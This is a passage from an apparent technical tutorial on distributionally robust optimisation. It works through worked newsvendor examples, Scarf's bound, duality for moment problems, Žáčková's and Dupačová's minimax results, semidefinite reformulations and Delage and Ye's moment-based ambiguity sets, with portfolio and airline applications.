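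A set of priors is rectangular if it contains every combination of its probabilities for the next piece of news with its conditional probabilities for what follows. The set for the urn fails this condition. With 20 black balls, the probability of "not yellow" is 5/9 and the probability of red given "not yellow" is 3/5. With 40 black balls, the two numbers are 7/9 and 3/7. Both products are 1/3, as they must be with 30 red balls out of 90, but combining 5/9 with 3/7 gives 5/21, so the set does not contain that combination.

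A rectangular set must also combine 7/9 with 3/5, which makes the probability of red 7/15. Over the smallest rectangular set containing the original one, "black or yellow" is worth only 53 and "red or yellow" is still worth 56, so the person prefers "red or yellow" from the start and never reverses, but no longer makes Ellsberg's usual choice. The enlarged set also includes a prior corresponding to 42 red balls, although the person knows there are 30.

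Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is a problem for this urn. They answer the complaint about impossible priors by distinguishing the probability laws a person thinks possible from the priors that represent that person's preferences. Only the second set reflects how the person reasons, including planning backwards from the last decision. Enlarging the set of priors also leaves beliefs about the next piece of news unchanged.

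They find rectangular sets natural when people form beliefs one step at a time. For example, a quantity might rise or fall by 1 each period, where the probability of a rise lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and may differ from one period to the next. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) derive a similar condition for smooth preferences in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*.

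### Reversals in inventory planning

*Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints* (Xin and Goldberg, 2013) extends Scarf's problem to several periods. The seller knows the mean, variance and range of demand in each period, and demand is independent across periods. Xin and Goldberg compare a seller who chooses a complete plan at the start with one who repeats the worst-case calculation before each order.

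In one example, the seller starts with 10 units and can add stock for free. First-period demand must lie between 1 and 3, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Only one distribution fits, in which demand is 1 or 3 with equal probability, so the stock falls to 9 or 7. Second-period demand has mean 8 and standard deviation 2, and each unit left over or short costs 1.

The best plan at the start adds nothing, whether the stock is 7 or 9. The worst distribution for a stock of 7 puts demand at 4.8 or 9.2, and the worst for a stock of 9 puts it at 6.8 or 11.2. But the plan faces a single distribution of second-period demand, and no distribution is the worst for both stocks. The most harmful one for the whole plan puts demand at 6 or 10 with equal probability, which makes the expected second-period cost 2. Planning to raise a stock of 7 to 8 would increase the worst-case expected cost to about 2.06.

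Once the seller sees that the stock is 7, the worst-case expected cost of staying there is √5, or about 2.24. Raising the stock to 8 reduces it to 2, so the seller abandons the plan. The two possible stock levels hedged each other, as bets on red and black do, until one of them occurred. A seller who recalculates each period has a worst-case total cost of 17 + √5/2, or about 18.12, compared with 18 for the original plan.

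The set is not rectangular, because second-period demand must have the same distribution whatever happened in the first period. A rectangular set would fix only the mean and variance of demand given past demand, and let the rest of the distribution depend on the past. A seller who recalculates each period is in effect guarding against this larger set. The larger set also makes the problem easier to solve, since the seller can work backwards from the last period and some policy of refilling to a target level is always optimal. The original problem may have no optimal policy of this form.

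Even without rectangularity, the conflict does not always arise. If costs, means, variances and ranges are the same in every period, and the initial stock is not above the target, refilling to the same target each time is optimal for both kinds of seller. The stock returns to the target whatever past demand was, so an opponent who adapts to past demand gains nothing. More generally, the conflict is absent whenever the targets never fall from one period to the next.

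The link between optimisation and the economics of ambiguity is also easiest to trace in work on sequential decisions. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published robust versions of dynamic programming in 2005, and Xin and Goldberg treat rectangularity as a concept that these papers share with Epstein and Schneider. It is not clear which optimisation paper first cited Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem. *Distributionally Robust Inventory Control When Demand Is a Martingale*, a recent paper, cites Scarf and the later economics of Epstein and Schneider and of Hansen and Sargent, but not Gilboa and Schmeidler.

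## How a worst case over infinitely many distributions becomes a finite problem

The short proof of Scarf's bound relies on writing a shortage in terms of an absolute value, a trick that works for few other costs. A general method starts from the moment problem, which is to find how large an expected cost can be when certain averages are known.

Let ℓ(z) be the cost of a fixed decision when the uncertain quantity Z takes the value z, and let Ω be the set of possible values. The decision maker knows the expected values y₁, …, y_J of J functions g₁, …, g_J. The problem is to

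maximise E_P[ℓ(Z)] over all distributions P on Ω with E_P[g_j(Z)] = y_j for j = 1, …, J.

In Scarf's case, J is 2 and ℓ is the shortage. The two functions are demand and its square, with expected values 100 and 900 + 100² = 10,900. The functions need not be powers of demand. For example, if g is 1 when demand exceeds 150 and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability that demand exceeds 150.

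Mathematicians studied such problems long before anyone applied them to inventory. According to Bertsimas and Popescu's *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory* (1999), Pafnuty Chebyshev stated one in 1874 without proof, and his student Andrei Markov solved it ten years later in his doctoral thesis.

### A few values are enough

Although the set contains infinitely many distributions, finding the worst case only requires checking the simplest of them. Suppose demand is 40, 80, 120 or 160, with probabilities 5/64, 27/64, 27/64 and 5/64, so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 30. With an order of 122.5, only a demand of 160 causes a shortage, so the expected shortage is 37.5 × 5/64, or about 2.9.

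Changing the four probabilities in the proportions −1, +3, −3 and +1 does not affect their sum or the mean and variance of demand. An opponent who wants a larger shortage can continue this change until the probability of 40 reaches zero. Demand is then 80, 120 or 160, with probabilities 42/64, 12/64 and 10/64, and the expected shortage has doubled to about 5.9.

The same step works in general. The probabilities must satisfy J + 1 linear equations, one for each of the J moments and one because they add up to 1. If the distribution puts probability on more than J + 1 values, the opponent can shift probability among them without breaking any equation. The expected cost changes at a constant rate along the shift, so there is at least one direction in which it does not fall. The opponent shifts probability in that direction until one value's probability reaches zero, and repeats this until at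 most J + 1 values remain.

Continuous distributions need one extra step. Hans Richter in 1957 and Werner Rogosinski in 1958 proved that a distribution on finitely many values can reproduce any finite list of a continuous distribution's expected values. Matching the J moments and the expected cost takes at most J + 2 values, the number Bertsimas and Popescu give. The shifting argument then removes one more, which lowers the limit to the J + 1 that Dupačová (2009) gives in *Minimax Stochastic Programs and beyond*.

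For Scarf's problem, this leaves three demand levels and their probabilities as the six unknowns. The problem is finite but awkward to solve, because the expected cost is not a concave function of the demand levels, so a search can stop at a distribution that is only locally the worst.

### The cheapest curve above the cost

The dual problem avoids this by searching over curves instead of distributions. Choose a constant a₀ and a coefficient a_j for each moment function so that the combined curve is never below the cost. The expected value of the curve is then at least the expected cost, whatever the distribution. It is also easy to compute, because it depends only on the known moments. Every such curve gives an upper bound, and the dual looks for the lowest:

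minimise a₀ + a₁y₁ + … + a_J y_J

subject to a₀ + a₁g₁(z) + … + a_J g_J(z) ≥ ℓ(z) for every z in Ω.

Suppose a seller could buy contracts that pay 1, D and D² dollars, where D is demand, at prices equal to their expected values of 1, 100 and 10,900 dollars. The dual problem is then to find the cheapest bundle of these contracts that always pays at least one dollar for each unit of shortage.

For an order of 122.5 the best curve is the parabola

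(d − 85)²/150.

The parabola (d − 85)²/150 is zero at a demand of 85 and equals the shortage, 37.5, at 160. Subtracting d − 122.5 from it leaves (d − 160)²/150. Neither square can be negative, so the parabola is never below the shortage. The average squared distance of demand from 85 is 900 + 15² = 1,125, so the parabola's expected value is 1,125/150 = 7.5. No distribution with this mean and standard deviation can have a larger expected shortage. The distribution that gives 85 a probability of 0.8 and 160 a probability of 0.2 has an expected shortage of exactly 7.5, which proves that both the parabola and the distribution are optimal.

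The parabola can be found without knowing the answer, because any parabola that touches both straight pieces of the shortage function for an order q has the form (d − q + r)²/(4r). It touches them at d = q − r and d = q + r. The table shows four such parabolas for an order of 122.5.

| Contact points | Parabola | Bound on expected shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 102.5 and 142.5 | (d − 102.5)²/80 | 11.3 |
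| 92.5 and 152.5 | (d − 92.5)²/120 | 8.0 |
| 85 and 160 | (d − 85)²/150 | 7.5 |
| 72.5 and 172.5 | (d − 72.5)²/200 | 8.3 |

All four bounds are valid. For a general r the bound is

¼(r + (σ² + (q − μ)²)/r) − ½(q − μ),

which is lowest when r² = σ² + (q − μ)². Putting this r back gives Scarf's formula, ½(r − (q − μ)). Van Eekelen (2024), in *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations*, describes Scarf's own argument as a use of duality too.

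The contact points also identify the worst distribution. A worst distribution can have probability only where the best curve touches the cost, since otherwise the curve's expected value would exceed the expected cost. This rule is called complementary slackness. *A Unified Framework for Generalized Moment Problems* (2022) combines it with the moment conditions and with tangency to get a system of equations. In Scarf's problem, the seven unknowns are two demand levels, two probabilities and three coefficients. Of the seven equations, three come from the moments, two from contact and two from tangency.

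Duality also simplifies the choice of the order. For a fixed order the seller now minimises over parabolas, and choosing the order is a minimisation as well, so the seller can do both at once:

minimise 2q + 10(a₀ + 100a₁ + 10,900a₂)

subject to a₀ + a₁d + a₂d² ≥ 0 and a₀ + a₁d + a₂d² ≥ d − q for every d ≥ 0.

The minimum is 320, at q = 122.5. Subtracting 320 from the 1,000 that mean demand would bring in gives the guaranteed profit of 680. The problem is linear in the four unknowns but has infinitely many constraints, two for each possible demand.

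Those constraints apply only to demands of zero or more, which is why small orders needed separate treatment. For an order of 40, the best parabola meets the shortage function at 0 and touches it at 109. It is negative for some negative demands, which the seller has ruled out. Its expected value is 63.3, while a parabola that also had to stay above the shortage for negative demands would have an expected value of at least 63.5.

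### When the two values agree

The dual value can exceed the worst-case expectation but is never below it. Suppose demand lies between 40 and 160 and its mean is 40. Demand must then always be 40, so the probability that it exceeds 40 is zero. The dual value is the lowest value a straight line can take at 40 if it is at least 1 at every demand above 40. Any such line is also at least 1 at 40 itself, so the dual value is 1.

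The example fails because 40 is the lowest possible mean. The two values agree whenever the known moments lie in the interior of the set of possible moments, meaning that any slightly different list of moments would also belong to some distribution. Scarf's problem meets this condition whenever the mean and the standard deviation are positive. Bertsimas and Popescu credit the one-variable result to Keiiti Isii and Samuel Karlin, who found it independently in 1960, and credit Isii with extending it to several variables in 1963. If the moments are on the boundary, the values still agree once the dual's constraints are dropped for outcomes that no permitted distribution can produce. In the example, that leaves only the constraint at a demand of 40, where the line can be zero.

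Kuhn and colleagues' proof shows why the interior matters. The worst-case expectation is a concave function of the moments, because mixing two distributions mixes both their moments and their expected costs. The dual value is the lowest height, at the given moments, of any plane that lies on or above this function's graph. In the interior of its domain, a concave function is continuous and has a plane that touches it, so the two values agree. At the edge it can drop suddenly, and then every plane stays above it. *On duality theory of conic linear problems* (Shapiro, 2000) derives conditions for agreement from a general theory of linear problems over cones, which are sets closed under addition and multiplication by positive numbers.

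### Žáčková's two-person game

Scarf had solved one problem, and the step to a whole class of them came from Prague, where Žáčková (later Dupačová) was working on linear programs with random coefficients. The usual theory assumed that their distribution was known. In the 2009 lecture she recalled that the statistician Jaroslav Hájek suggested around 1964, "what if you try minimax."

Žáčková (1966), in *On minimax solutions of stochastic linear programming problems*, considers a decision maker who chooses quantities x to maximise a linear revenue under linear constraints, before learning the coefficients. Violating a constraint incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. Expected revenue minus expected penalties is the payoff in a two-person game, in which an opponent chooses the distribution from a given set and gains whatever the decision maker loses. The newsvendor problem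 fits this form because profit equals 8q − 10(q − D)+, where the order q should not exceed demand D and each unit of violation costs 10.

Marius Iosifescu and Radu Theodorescu had proposed a similar game in 1963. Their solution was a mixed strategy, in which the decision maker picks among decisions at random. Žáčková instead defined the solution as one definite decision, as DRO does today.

The main theorem gives conditions under which it makes no difference who moves first:

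max over x of min over F of H(x, F) = min over F of max over x of H(x, F),

where H is the payoff and F the distribution. If the penalties are convex, the payoff is concave in x. It is linear in F because it is an expected value. Žáčková could then apply a minimax theorem that Ky Fan had published in 1953, provided that the set of distributions is convex and compact and that rare extreme outcomes contribute little to the averages, uniformly over the set. The common value may still be infinite, and then no best decision exists.

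Compactness means, roughly, that distributions in the set cannot approach a limit outside it. Scarf's set is not compact. It contains the distributions described earlier, in which demand is almost always 100 and a rare spike produces all the variance. As the spike becomes rarer and higher, these distributions approach a constant demand of 100, which has zero variance and so lies outside the set. Žáčková avoided this problem by assuming only an upper limit on the variance. This does not change Scarf's order, because a smaller variance only lowers the largest expected shortage.

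The theorem does not show how to compute a solution, but Žáčková also identified cases that reduce to an ordinary linear program. In one, the constraints' limits are independent and the decision maker knows the range and mean of each.

### Known range and known mean

Suppose demand lies between a and b and has mean μ. If the cost is a convex function of demand, the straight line joining its values at a and b is never below it. This line is the best dual curve. Its expected value depends only on the mean, and a distribution with all its probability at a and b has the same expected cost. For the mean to be μ, the higher value b must have probability

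(μ − a)/(b − a).

With an order of 122.5, demand between 40 and 160 and a mean of 100, the line rises from 0 at a demand of 40 to 37.5 at a demand of 160, and its expected value is 18.75. That is the largest possible expected shortage, compared with 7.5 when the seller knows the standard deviation instead of the range.

Unlike Scarf's worst distribution, this one is the same for every order. Dupačová says in *Stochastic Programming: Minimax Approach* (2001), an encyclopedia entry, that this is exceptional. When it happens, the robust problem is an ordinary one with a known distribution. The seller orders b if the probability of b is greater than c/p, and a if it is smaller. In the example the probability is 0.5 and c/p is 0.2, so the seller orders 160, the quantity compared earlier with the order that minimises regret. The guaranteed profit is 1,000 − 320 = 680, which equals Scarf's guarantee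 only by coincidence.

If the seller knows only the range and mean of demand, the recommended order jumps from 160 at a unit cost of 4.9 to 40 at 5.1, while Scarf's rule gives about 100 at both costs. The jump occurs because the range and mean allow a distribution so extreme that no order between the two ends of the range is ever better than both ends.

The same information also limits the expected profit of a seller who learned the distribution. By Jensen's inequality, a convex cost has its lowest expected value when demand is constant. With a price of 10 and a cost of 2, such a seller could expect to earn at least 680 and at most 800. Aharon Ben-Tal and Eithan Hochman showed in 1972 how to narrow such bounds by dividing the range. Suppose the seller knows that demand is below 100 half the time, averaging 75, and above 100 the other half, averaging 125. With an order of 122.5, only the upper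 half can cause a shortage. Drawing the line from 100 to 160 instead of from 40 to 160 reduces the largest expected shortage from 18.75 to 7.8.

With several constraints, Žáčková's worst-case payoff is concave and piecewise linear, and the linear program has one row for each piece. There can be up to 3^m pieces for m constraints, because each planned use can be below, inside or above the range of its limit, so ten constraints could require 59,049 rows. A modern formulation avoids this by adding two variables per constraint, one for the violation at each end of the range.

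If the mean is known only to lie between two limits, the same program works with the lowest mean. Žáčková also covered random coefficients whose means are at the midpoints of their ranges, and coefficients with known ranges but unknown means. In the last case each constraint takes its worst possible form, as in robust optimisation. This result came seven years before Soyster's paper.

For a known mean and a limit on the variance, Žáčková cited Richter and wrote down the dual, in which a parabola lies above the violation. She called finding a solution "much more difficult". Her paper does not cite Scarf, who had solved that problem for one constraint. By 1977 both Dupačová and R. Jagannathan had published an explicit worst-case formula for independent penalties, which treats each constraint separately, but adding covariances makes the problem much harder.

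### Demand with a single peak

A worst case with demand at only two levels is hard to believe for most products. Dupačová (1986), in *Stochastic Programming with Incomplete Information*, shows how to exclude it by requiring the distribution to be unimodal, meaning it has a single peak, or mode. The method turns the new problem back into an ordinary moment problem.

Any unimodal demand with mode M can be produced by drawing a value U from some distribution and then drawing demand uniformly between M and U. Averaging the cost over the second draw gives a new cost that depends only on U and is convex if the original cost is. Since demand is on average halfway between M and U, a mean demand of μ requires U to have mean 2μ − M. So U has a known range and a known mean, and for a convex cost its worst distribution puts all its probability at the two ends of the range.

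If demand again ranges from 40 to 160, with both its mean and its mode at 100, then in the worst case U is 40 or 160 with equal probability. Demand is then uniform from 40 to 100 half the time and from 100 to 160 the other half, so it is uniform over the whole range. For an order of 122.5, the largest expected shortage drops from 18.75 to 5.9. The best order is the 0.8 quantile of the uniform distribution, 136, which guarantees a profit of 704 instead of 680. The same order minimised the largest regret when the seller knew only the range and the mean.

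The seller does not need to know the mode here, because the uniform distribution is the worst case for any mode whenever the mean is the midpoint of the range. If the mean is lower, the worst case adds some probability at the bottom of the range. With a mean of 88, worst-case demand is 40 with probability 0.2 and uniform over the range otherwise, and the best order is 130.

Dupačová's 1987 article in *Stochastics* on the minimax approach covers problems in which some distributions are known and others are not. In reservoir planning, for example, long records can give a good estimate of the distribution of monthly inflows, but future demand for water is much less certain.

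### When the moments are estimates

All of these results take the moments as given, but a seller usually has to estimate them. Dupačová (2005), in *Uncertainties in stochastic programming models*, calls this an additional level of uncertainty. The coefficients of the dual solution measure how sensitive the bound is to each moment. In the parabola for an order of 122.5, the coefficient of d² is 1/150. If the standard deviation is 31 instead of 30, the expected value of D² rises by 61, and the bound rises by about 61/150, or 0.41. The exact increase is 0.40.

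The old parabola also still gives an upper bound after any change in the moments, because it still lies above the shortage. If the mean is 110, the parabola's expected value is 1,525/150, or about 10.2, and the exact worst case is 10.

Dupačová also studied what happens as the sample grows. Suppose the sets of possible outcomes and permitted decisions are both closed and bounded, and the cost is continuous in the outcome and convex in the decision. If the estimated moments converge to the true ones, the worst-case value converges too, and every limit of the estimated best decisions is a best decision under the true moments. For one uncertain quantity, a separate argument also allows the range to be estimated from the smallest and largest observations.

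Convergence gives little assurance about a small sample. In the ten days of sales from the first section, demand ran from 62 to 152 with an average of 102. A seller who takes those figures as the true range and mean will order 152 and expect a guaranteed profit of 1,020 − 304 = 716. If the true range is 40 to 160 and the true mean is 100, that order guarantees only 656. The observed range tends to be too narrow, because it can never be wider than the true one. A seller who wants protection against such errors has to build uncertainty about the moments into the set of distributions.

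For decades, computation was a greater obstacle than estimation. Dupačová's encyclopedia entry attributes the small number of real applications to numerical difficulties. Most of those applications used the simple special cases above.

### Semidefinite programs and what remains hard

The difficulty was the dual's infinite list of constraints. If the known moments are ordinary powers and the cost consists of polynomial pieces, each constraint requires some polynomial to be non-negative over an interval. Bertsimas and Popescu used a classical fact to replace this with a finite condition. A polynomial in one variable is non-negative everywhere exactly when it is a sum of squares, and this holds exactly when a positive semidefinite matrix generates its coefficients. A symmetric matrix X is positive semidefinite if vᵀXv is never negative for any vector v. For (d − 85)² the matrix is

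| | 1 | d |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 7,225 | −85 |
| **d** | −85 | 1 |

and adding up each entry times its row and column labels gives 7,225 − 170d + d².

Substitutions extend the test to intervals. A polynomial g(d) is non-negative for every d ≥ 0 exactly when g(t²) is non-negative for every t, and a similar substitution handles intervals with two finite end points. The seller's two infinite families of constraints therefore become conditions on a few matrices, which have only k + 1 rows when k moments are known. Optimising a linear function under such conditions is a semidefinite program, which standard algorithms solve efficiently.

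Bertsimas and Popescu (2005) published the method in the *SIAM Journal on Optimization* as a way to bound probabilities. *A Conic Programming Approach to Generalized Tchebycheff Inequalities* (2002) uses semidefinite programming to bound the expected value of any piecewise polynomial, including costs from inventory theory.

The method also shows where textbook inequalities are loose. Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound of 900/100² = 9 per cent on the probability that demand reaches 200. In dual terms, it uses the parabola ((d − 100)/100)². The parabola ((d − 91)/109)² is also at least 1 for every demand of 200 or more, but its expected value is only 8.3 per cent. A distribution in which demand is always either 91 or 200 attains that figure, so no better bound exists. Bertsimas and Popescu traced the sharper inequality to an exercise in a 1937 textbook by J. V. Uspensky, and found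 that later textbooks had mostly ignored it.

Van Eekelen extended the dual to averages taken only over days when some event occurs. Such an average is a ratio of two expected values, so it is not linear in the probabilities, but rescaling them makes the problem linear again. Suppose the seller learns that a day's demand will exceed 90. If demand is normal, its average on such days is about 118. Under the worst distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, it is 190, because demand could be exactly 90 on nine days out of ten and 190 on the tenth.

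Problems with several uncertain quantities vary more in difficulty. If the decision maker knows the means and covariances, and the quantities can take any positive or negative value, Bertsimas and Popescu's bounds remain easy to compute for many events. Suppose two products each have mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. The probability that total demand reaches 300 is then at most about 15 per cent if the demands are uncorrelated, and at most about 26 per cent if they always move together.

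Requiring the quantities to be non-negative, as demand is, makes the general problem NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The dual constraint becomes hard to check. A computer can quickly test whether a quadratic function of many variables is non-negative everywhere, but testing whether it is non-negative whenever the variables are non-negative is NP-hard. Knowing third or higher moments also makes the problem NP-hard, even without the sign restriction, because a cubic polynomial in many variables can encode a hard logic puzzle.

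A seller with many products can drop the requirement that demand be non-negative. This enlarges the set of distributions, so the resulting guarantee is still valid but may be lower than necessary. For one product and an order of 40, dropping the requirement raised the bound on the expected shortage only from 63.3 to 63.5.

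## Sets of distributions built from estimated means and covariances

An investor with many shares has a harder problem than Scarf's seller, because the shares' uncertain returns tend to move together and the investor has only estimates of how they behave. A covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance matrix lists the covariance of every pair of shares, with each share's variance on the diagonal.

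### The worst value-at-risk of a portfolio

Banks often measure risk by value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio will exceed with a small probability ε, such as 5 per cent. In 2003 Laurent El Ghaoui, Maksim Oks and François Oustry worked out how large VaR can be when the investor knows the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the returns but not their distribution.

Although every share's return is uncertain, the investor only needs the worst distribution of one number, the portfolio's gain wᵀξ, where w lists the amounts invested and ξ the returns. The gain has mean wᵀμ and variance wᵀΣw, and share returns with mean μ and covariance Σ can produce any distribution with that mean and variance. One can construct such returns by giving each share a part that moves with the gain and adding noise, independent of the gain, that supplies the remaining covariance and cancels out in the portfolio's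 total.

The previous section's sharp version of Chebyshev's inequality gives it. The probability that a loss is k or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + k²), and a two-point distribution attains this bound. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for k gives

worst-case VaR = √((1 − ε)/ε)·√(wᵀΣw) − wᵀμ.

If returns are normal, the formula is the same except that a quantile of the normal distribution replaces the first square root.

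| ε | Multiplier in the worst case | Multiplier for normal returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | 1.28 |
| 5% | 4.36 | 1.64 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 3.09 |

Suppose an investor puts $50 into each of two shares. Each has a mean return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and the correlation between them is 0.28. The portfolio's mean gain is $6 and its standard deviation is $16. The 5 per cent VaR is about $20 if returns are normal. In the worst case it is about $64, and the investor loses about $64 with probability 0.05 and gains $9.67 otherwise.

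Both versions of the formula give portfolios with the lowest variance for their mean return, but the larger multiplier gives a portfolio with less variance. The robust investor's problem is convex, so a computer can solve it quickly even with many shares.

CVaR is the average loss over the worst share ε of outcomes, so unlike VaR it reflects how large the losses are beyond the threshold. The two have the same worst case over this set of distributions. The CVaR of a loss L is the minimum over a of a + E[(L − a)+]/ε. Finding this minimum is a newsvendor problem with order a, demand L and critical ratio 1 − ε, and applying Scarf's bound on the expected shortage gives the VaR formula above. *Distributionally Robust Portfolio under Moment Uncertainty*, a guide to the robust optimisation package RSOME, uses the CVaR form to set up a portfolio problem from Delage and Ye.

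El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry also let the means and covariances vary within limits and showed that the problem becomes a semidefinite program. An investor who uses their method still has to decide how wide the limits should be.

### Delage and Ye's set

Delage and Ye (2010) derived the limits from data in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*. Delage was then a doctoral student at Stanford, and the work won first place in the 2008 Nicholson Award, according to his list of publications.

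Let μ̂ and Σ̂ be the mean and covariance matrix of M past observations, and let S be the set of possible outcomes. In the notation of Delage (2011), in *On a Class of Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the ambiguity set contains every distribution on S that satisfies

(E[ξ] − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (E[ξ] − μ̂) ≤ γ₁

E[(ξ − μ̂)(ξ − μ̂)ᵀ] ⪯ (1 + γ₂)Σ̂.

The inequality with γ₁ restricts the true mean to an ellipsoid centred on the estimate. With one product, a standard deviation of 30 and γ₁ = 0.01, the true mean can be at most 0.1 standard deviations, or 3 units, from the estimate.

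With several products, the ellipsoid is longest in the directions where estimation errors are most likely. Suppose two products' demands each have a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of 0.8. If both true means are 10 below the estimates, the left-hand side is 0.12. If one is 10 below and the other 10 above, it is 1.11, nine times as much. A run of busy days raises both sample averages together, so errors in the same direction are much more common than errors in opposite directions.

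The inequality with γ₂ limits the spread. The symbol ⪯ means that the right-hand matrix minus the left-hand one is positive semidefinite. This means that any weighted sum of the uncertain quantities, such as the gain on a portfolio, has an average squared distance from its estimated mean of at most 1 + γ₂ times its estimated variance. With one product, an estimated variance of 900 and γ₂ = 0.1, the limit is 990.

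The set has an upper limit on the spread but no lower one, so it contains a distribution that puts all its probability on the estimated mean. As with Žáčková's limit on the variance, omitting the lower limit makes no difference to a newsvendor and makes the problem much easier to solve.

### Solving the problem

By the duality argument of the previous section, the worst-case expected cost is the lowest expected value of a quadratic curve that is never below the cost. The mean and spread are now known only within limits, so the expected value of the curve has to allow for both. Write z for ξ − μ̂, the departure from the estimated mean. The problem is to

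minimise t + √γ₁·‖Σ̂^½ b‖ + (1 + γ₂)·trace(Σ̂B)

subject to t + bᵀz + zᵀBz ≥ ℓ(x, μ̂ + z) for every possible z,

where B must be positive semidefinite. The minimisation is over the decision x and the curve's coefficients t, b and B together. The term with γ₁ is the most that an error in the mean can add to the curve's expected value, and the last term is the largest expected value of its quadratic part.

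The newsvendor example shows what each term costs. Treat the number of units sold, with a minus sign, as the cost, and consider an order of 122.5. The best curve when the moments are known is

−98.5 − 0.8z + z²/150.

With a variance of 900 its expected value is −98.5 + 6 = −92.5, so the seller's expected sales are at least 92.5 units and expected profit is at least 925 − 245 = 680. With γ₁ = 0.01 and γ₂ = 0.1, the error in the mean adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and the quadratic part rises from 6 to 6.6. These lower bounds fall to 89.5 units and 650. Uncertainty about the mean accounts for 24 of the 30 lost in guaranteed profit, and uncertainty about the variance for 6. Reoptimising the order for this larger set gives about 120.5 units and a guaranteed profit of about 651.

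In general the constraint must hold at every point of S, which means checking infinitely many points. Delage and Ye (2009), in *Going Beyond 1st and 2nd Moment Constraints in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give conditions under which an algorithm can do this in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem:

- The cost is the largest of K functions, each convex in the decision and concave in the uncertain quantities.
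- The set S is closed, convex and bounded.
- A computer can quickly find the value and slope of each function.

Their algorithm proposes a decision and a curve, then searches for an outcome where the cost is above the curve. If it finds one, it uses that outcome to rule out some of the remaining decisions and curves, and tries again.

Looking for such an outcome is easy because B is positive semidefinite. Each of the K functions is concave in the outcome and the curve is convex, so any local peak of a function minus the curve is also its highest point. If the set fixed the covariance matrix exactly, B would not have to be positive semidefinite, and the difference could have many separate peaks inside S. Delage and Ye list the exact mean, covariance and range as an intractable combination, but the exact mean and range with an upper limit on the covariance as a tractable one. A seller with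 many products can therefore require non-negative demand by also setting a maximum demand and replacing the exact covariances with an upper limit. With the exact covariances of the previous section, this requirement made the problem NP-hard.

The number of linear pieces, K, can still be a problem. The total shortage of ten products, for example, has one piece for each combination of products that might run out, or 1,024 in all.

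When the pieces are linear, no search is necessary. Suppose piece k of the cost is c_k + d_kᵀz, where c_k and d_k depend linearly on the decision. If the outcomes can take any value, the curve is above this piece everywhere exactly when the matrix

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| **first block** | B | ½(b − d_k) |
| **second block** | ½(b − d_k)ᵀ | t − c_k |

is positive semidefinite. The whole problem is then a semidefinite program with one such matrix for each piece. Delage (2011), in *Untying the Knot between a Stochastic Program and its Distribution*, states that this also works when S is a polygon or an ellipsoid. A concave utility function made of straight segments fits the same form, so the investor can be risk-averse. With 30 shares and five segments, the program has five matrices of 31 rows each.

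### How much data the guarantee needs

Suppose the observations are independent draws from the true distribution, and all possible outcomes lie within a distance R of the origin. Delage and Ye's set then contains the true distribution with probability greater than 1 − δ if γ₁ is of the order of

R²·log(1/δ)/M

and γ₂ is of the order of

R²·√log(1/δ)/√M.

Quadrupling the data divides γ₁ by four and γ₂ by two. The permitted error in the mean is proportional to the square root of γ₁, so it also halves. Greater confidence requires little extra data, because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

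If the set contains the true distribution, the worst-case expectation is a valid bound on the true expectation for every decision, including the one the optimisation selects. This removes the overfitting that affects sample-average approximation.

The guarantee can be weak in small samples, because a bound that holds for every distribution must allow for unusual ones. Suppose a seller has recorded average demand of 100 over 100 days and knows that demand lies between 40 and 160. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any distribution on that range, puts the true mean within 16.3 of the average with 95 per cent confidence. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of 5.9 if the standard deviation is 30. Even if the seller knew the standard deviation, guaranteed profit would be about 550 with the wider margin and 633 with the narrower one, compared with 680 if the mean were also known.

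### Tests on shares and airline fleets

Delage and Ye tested the method on portfolios of shares, using the prices of 30 stocks from 1992 to 2007 taken from Yahoo! Finance. In 300 experiments they compared the wealth of an investor who used their set with that of an investor who treated the empirical distribution as the true one, over the periods 2001 to 2004 and 2004 to 2007. Delage reports that the robust investor did better 79 per cent of the time and that the average improvement was 67 per cent, but does not define how the improvement was measured.

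The result supports using the set over plain sample-average approximation, which is known to overfit when there are many shares and few observations. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from allowing for errors in the moments, because the reported comparison leaves out an investor who takes the estimated mean and covariance as exact. Such an investor would also have held a more diversified portfolio. Share returns fit the theory's assumptions poorly, since their distribution changes over time. Delage's own reasons to distrust a probabilistic model include the possibility that the future will not behave like the past.

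A second application, to airline fleet planning, led to a surprising recommendation. Airlines sign contracts for aircraft 10 to 20 years ahead, when passenger demand and fuel prices are still unknown, and most plan for a single scenario. An airline can reassign its aircraft once it learns the prices, exploiting good prices and avoiding bad ones, so its profit for a given fleet is a convex function of prices. Variation around the average prices therefore never lowers its expected profit, even though planning for a single scenario looks like the "flaw of averages" from the first section.

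The worst distribution for such an airline has no variation. Delage proves that if a set of this kind contains a distribution, it also contains the one that puts all its probability on that distribution's mean. If the mean is known, the fleet that is best for average conditions is therefore also the best robust choice.

In three test cases with between 84 and 535 flights, Delage calculated upper bounds on how much an airline could gain by learning the true distribution and choosing its fleet again. The bounds were 6, 1 and 8 per cent of profit. Computing the exact gain is NP-hard in general. In the largest case, the average-based plan took 30 seconds to compute, while a stochastic program with 100 scenarios took six hours. The conclusion depends on the airline being risk-neutral and on the uncertainty affecting only its profits, not, say, how many aircraft are fit to fly.

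### Decisions that respond to what happens

In the airline's problem, reassigning aircraft is a later decision that depends on what the airline has learned. The best response is therefore a function that gives a decision for every possible outcome, and searching over all such functions is usually impossible. A common shortcut is a linear decision rule, which restricts the response to linear functions of the uncertain quantities.

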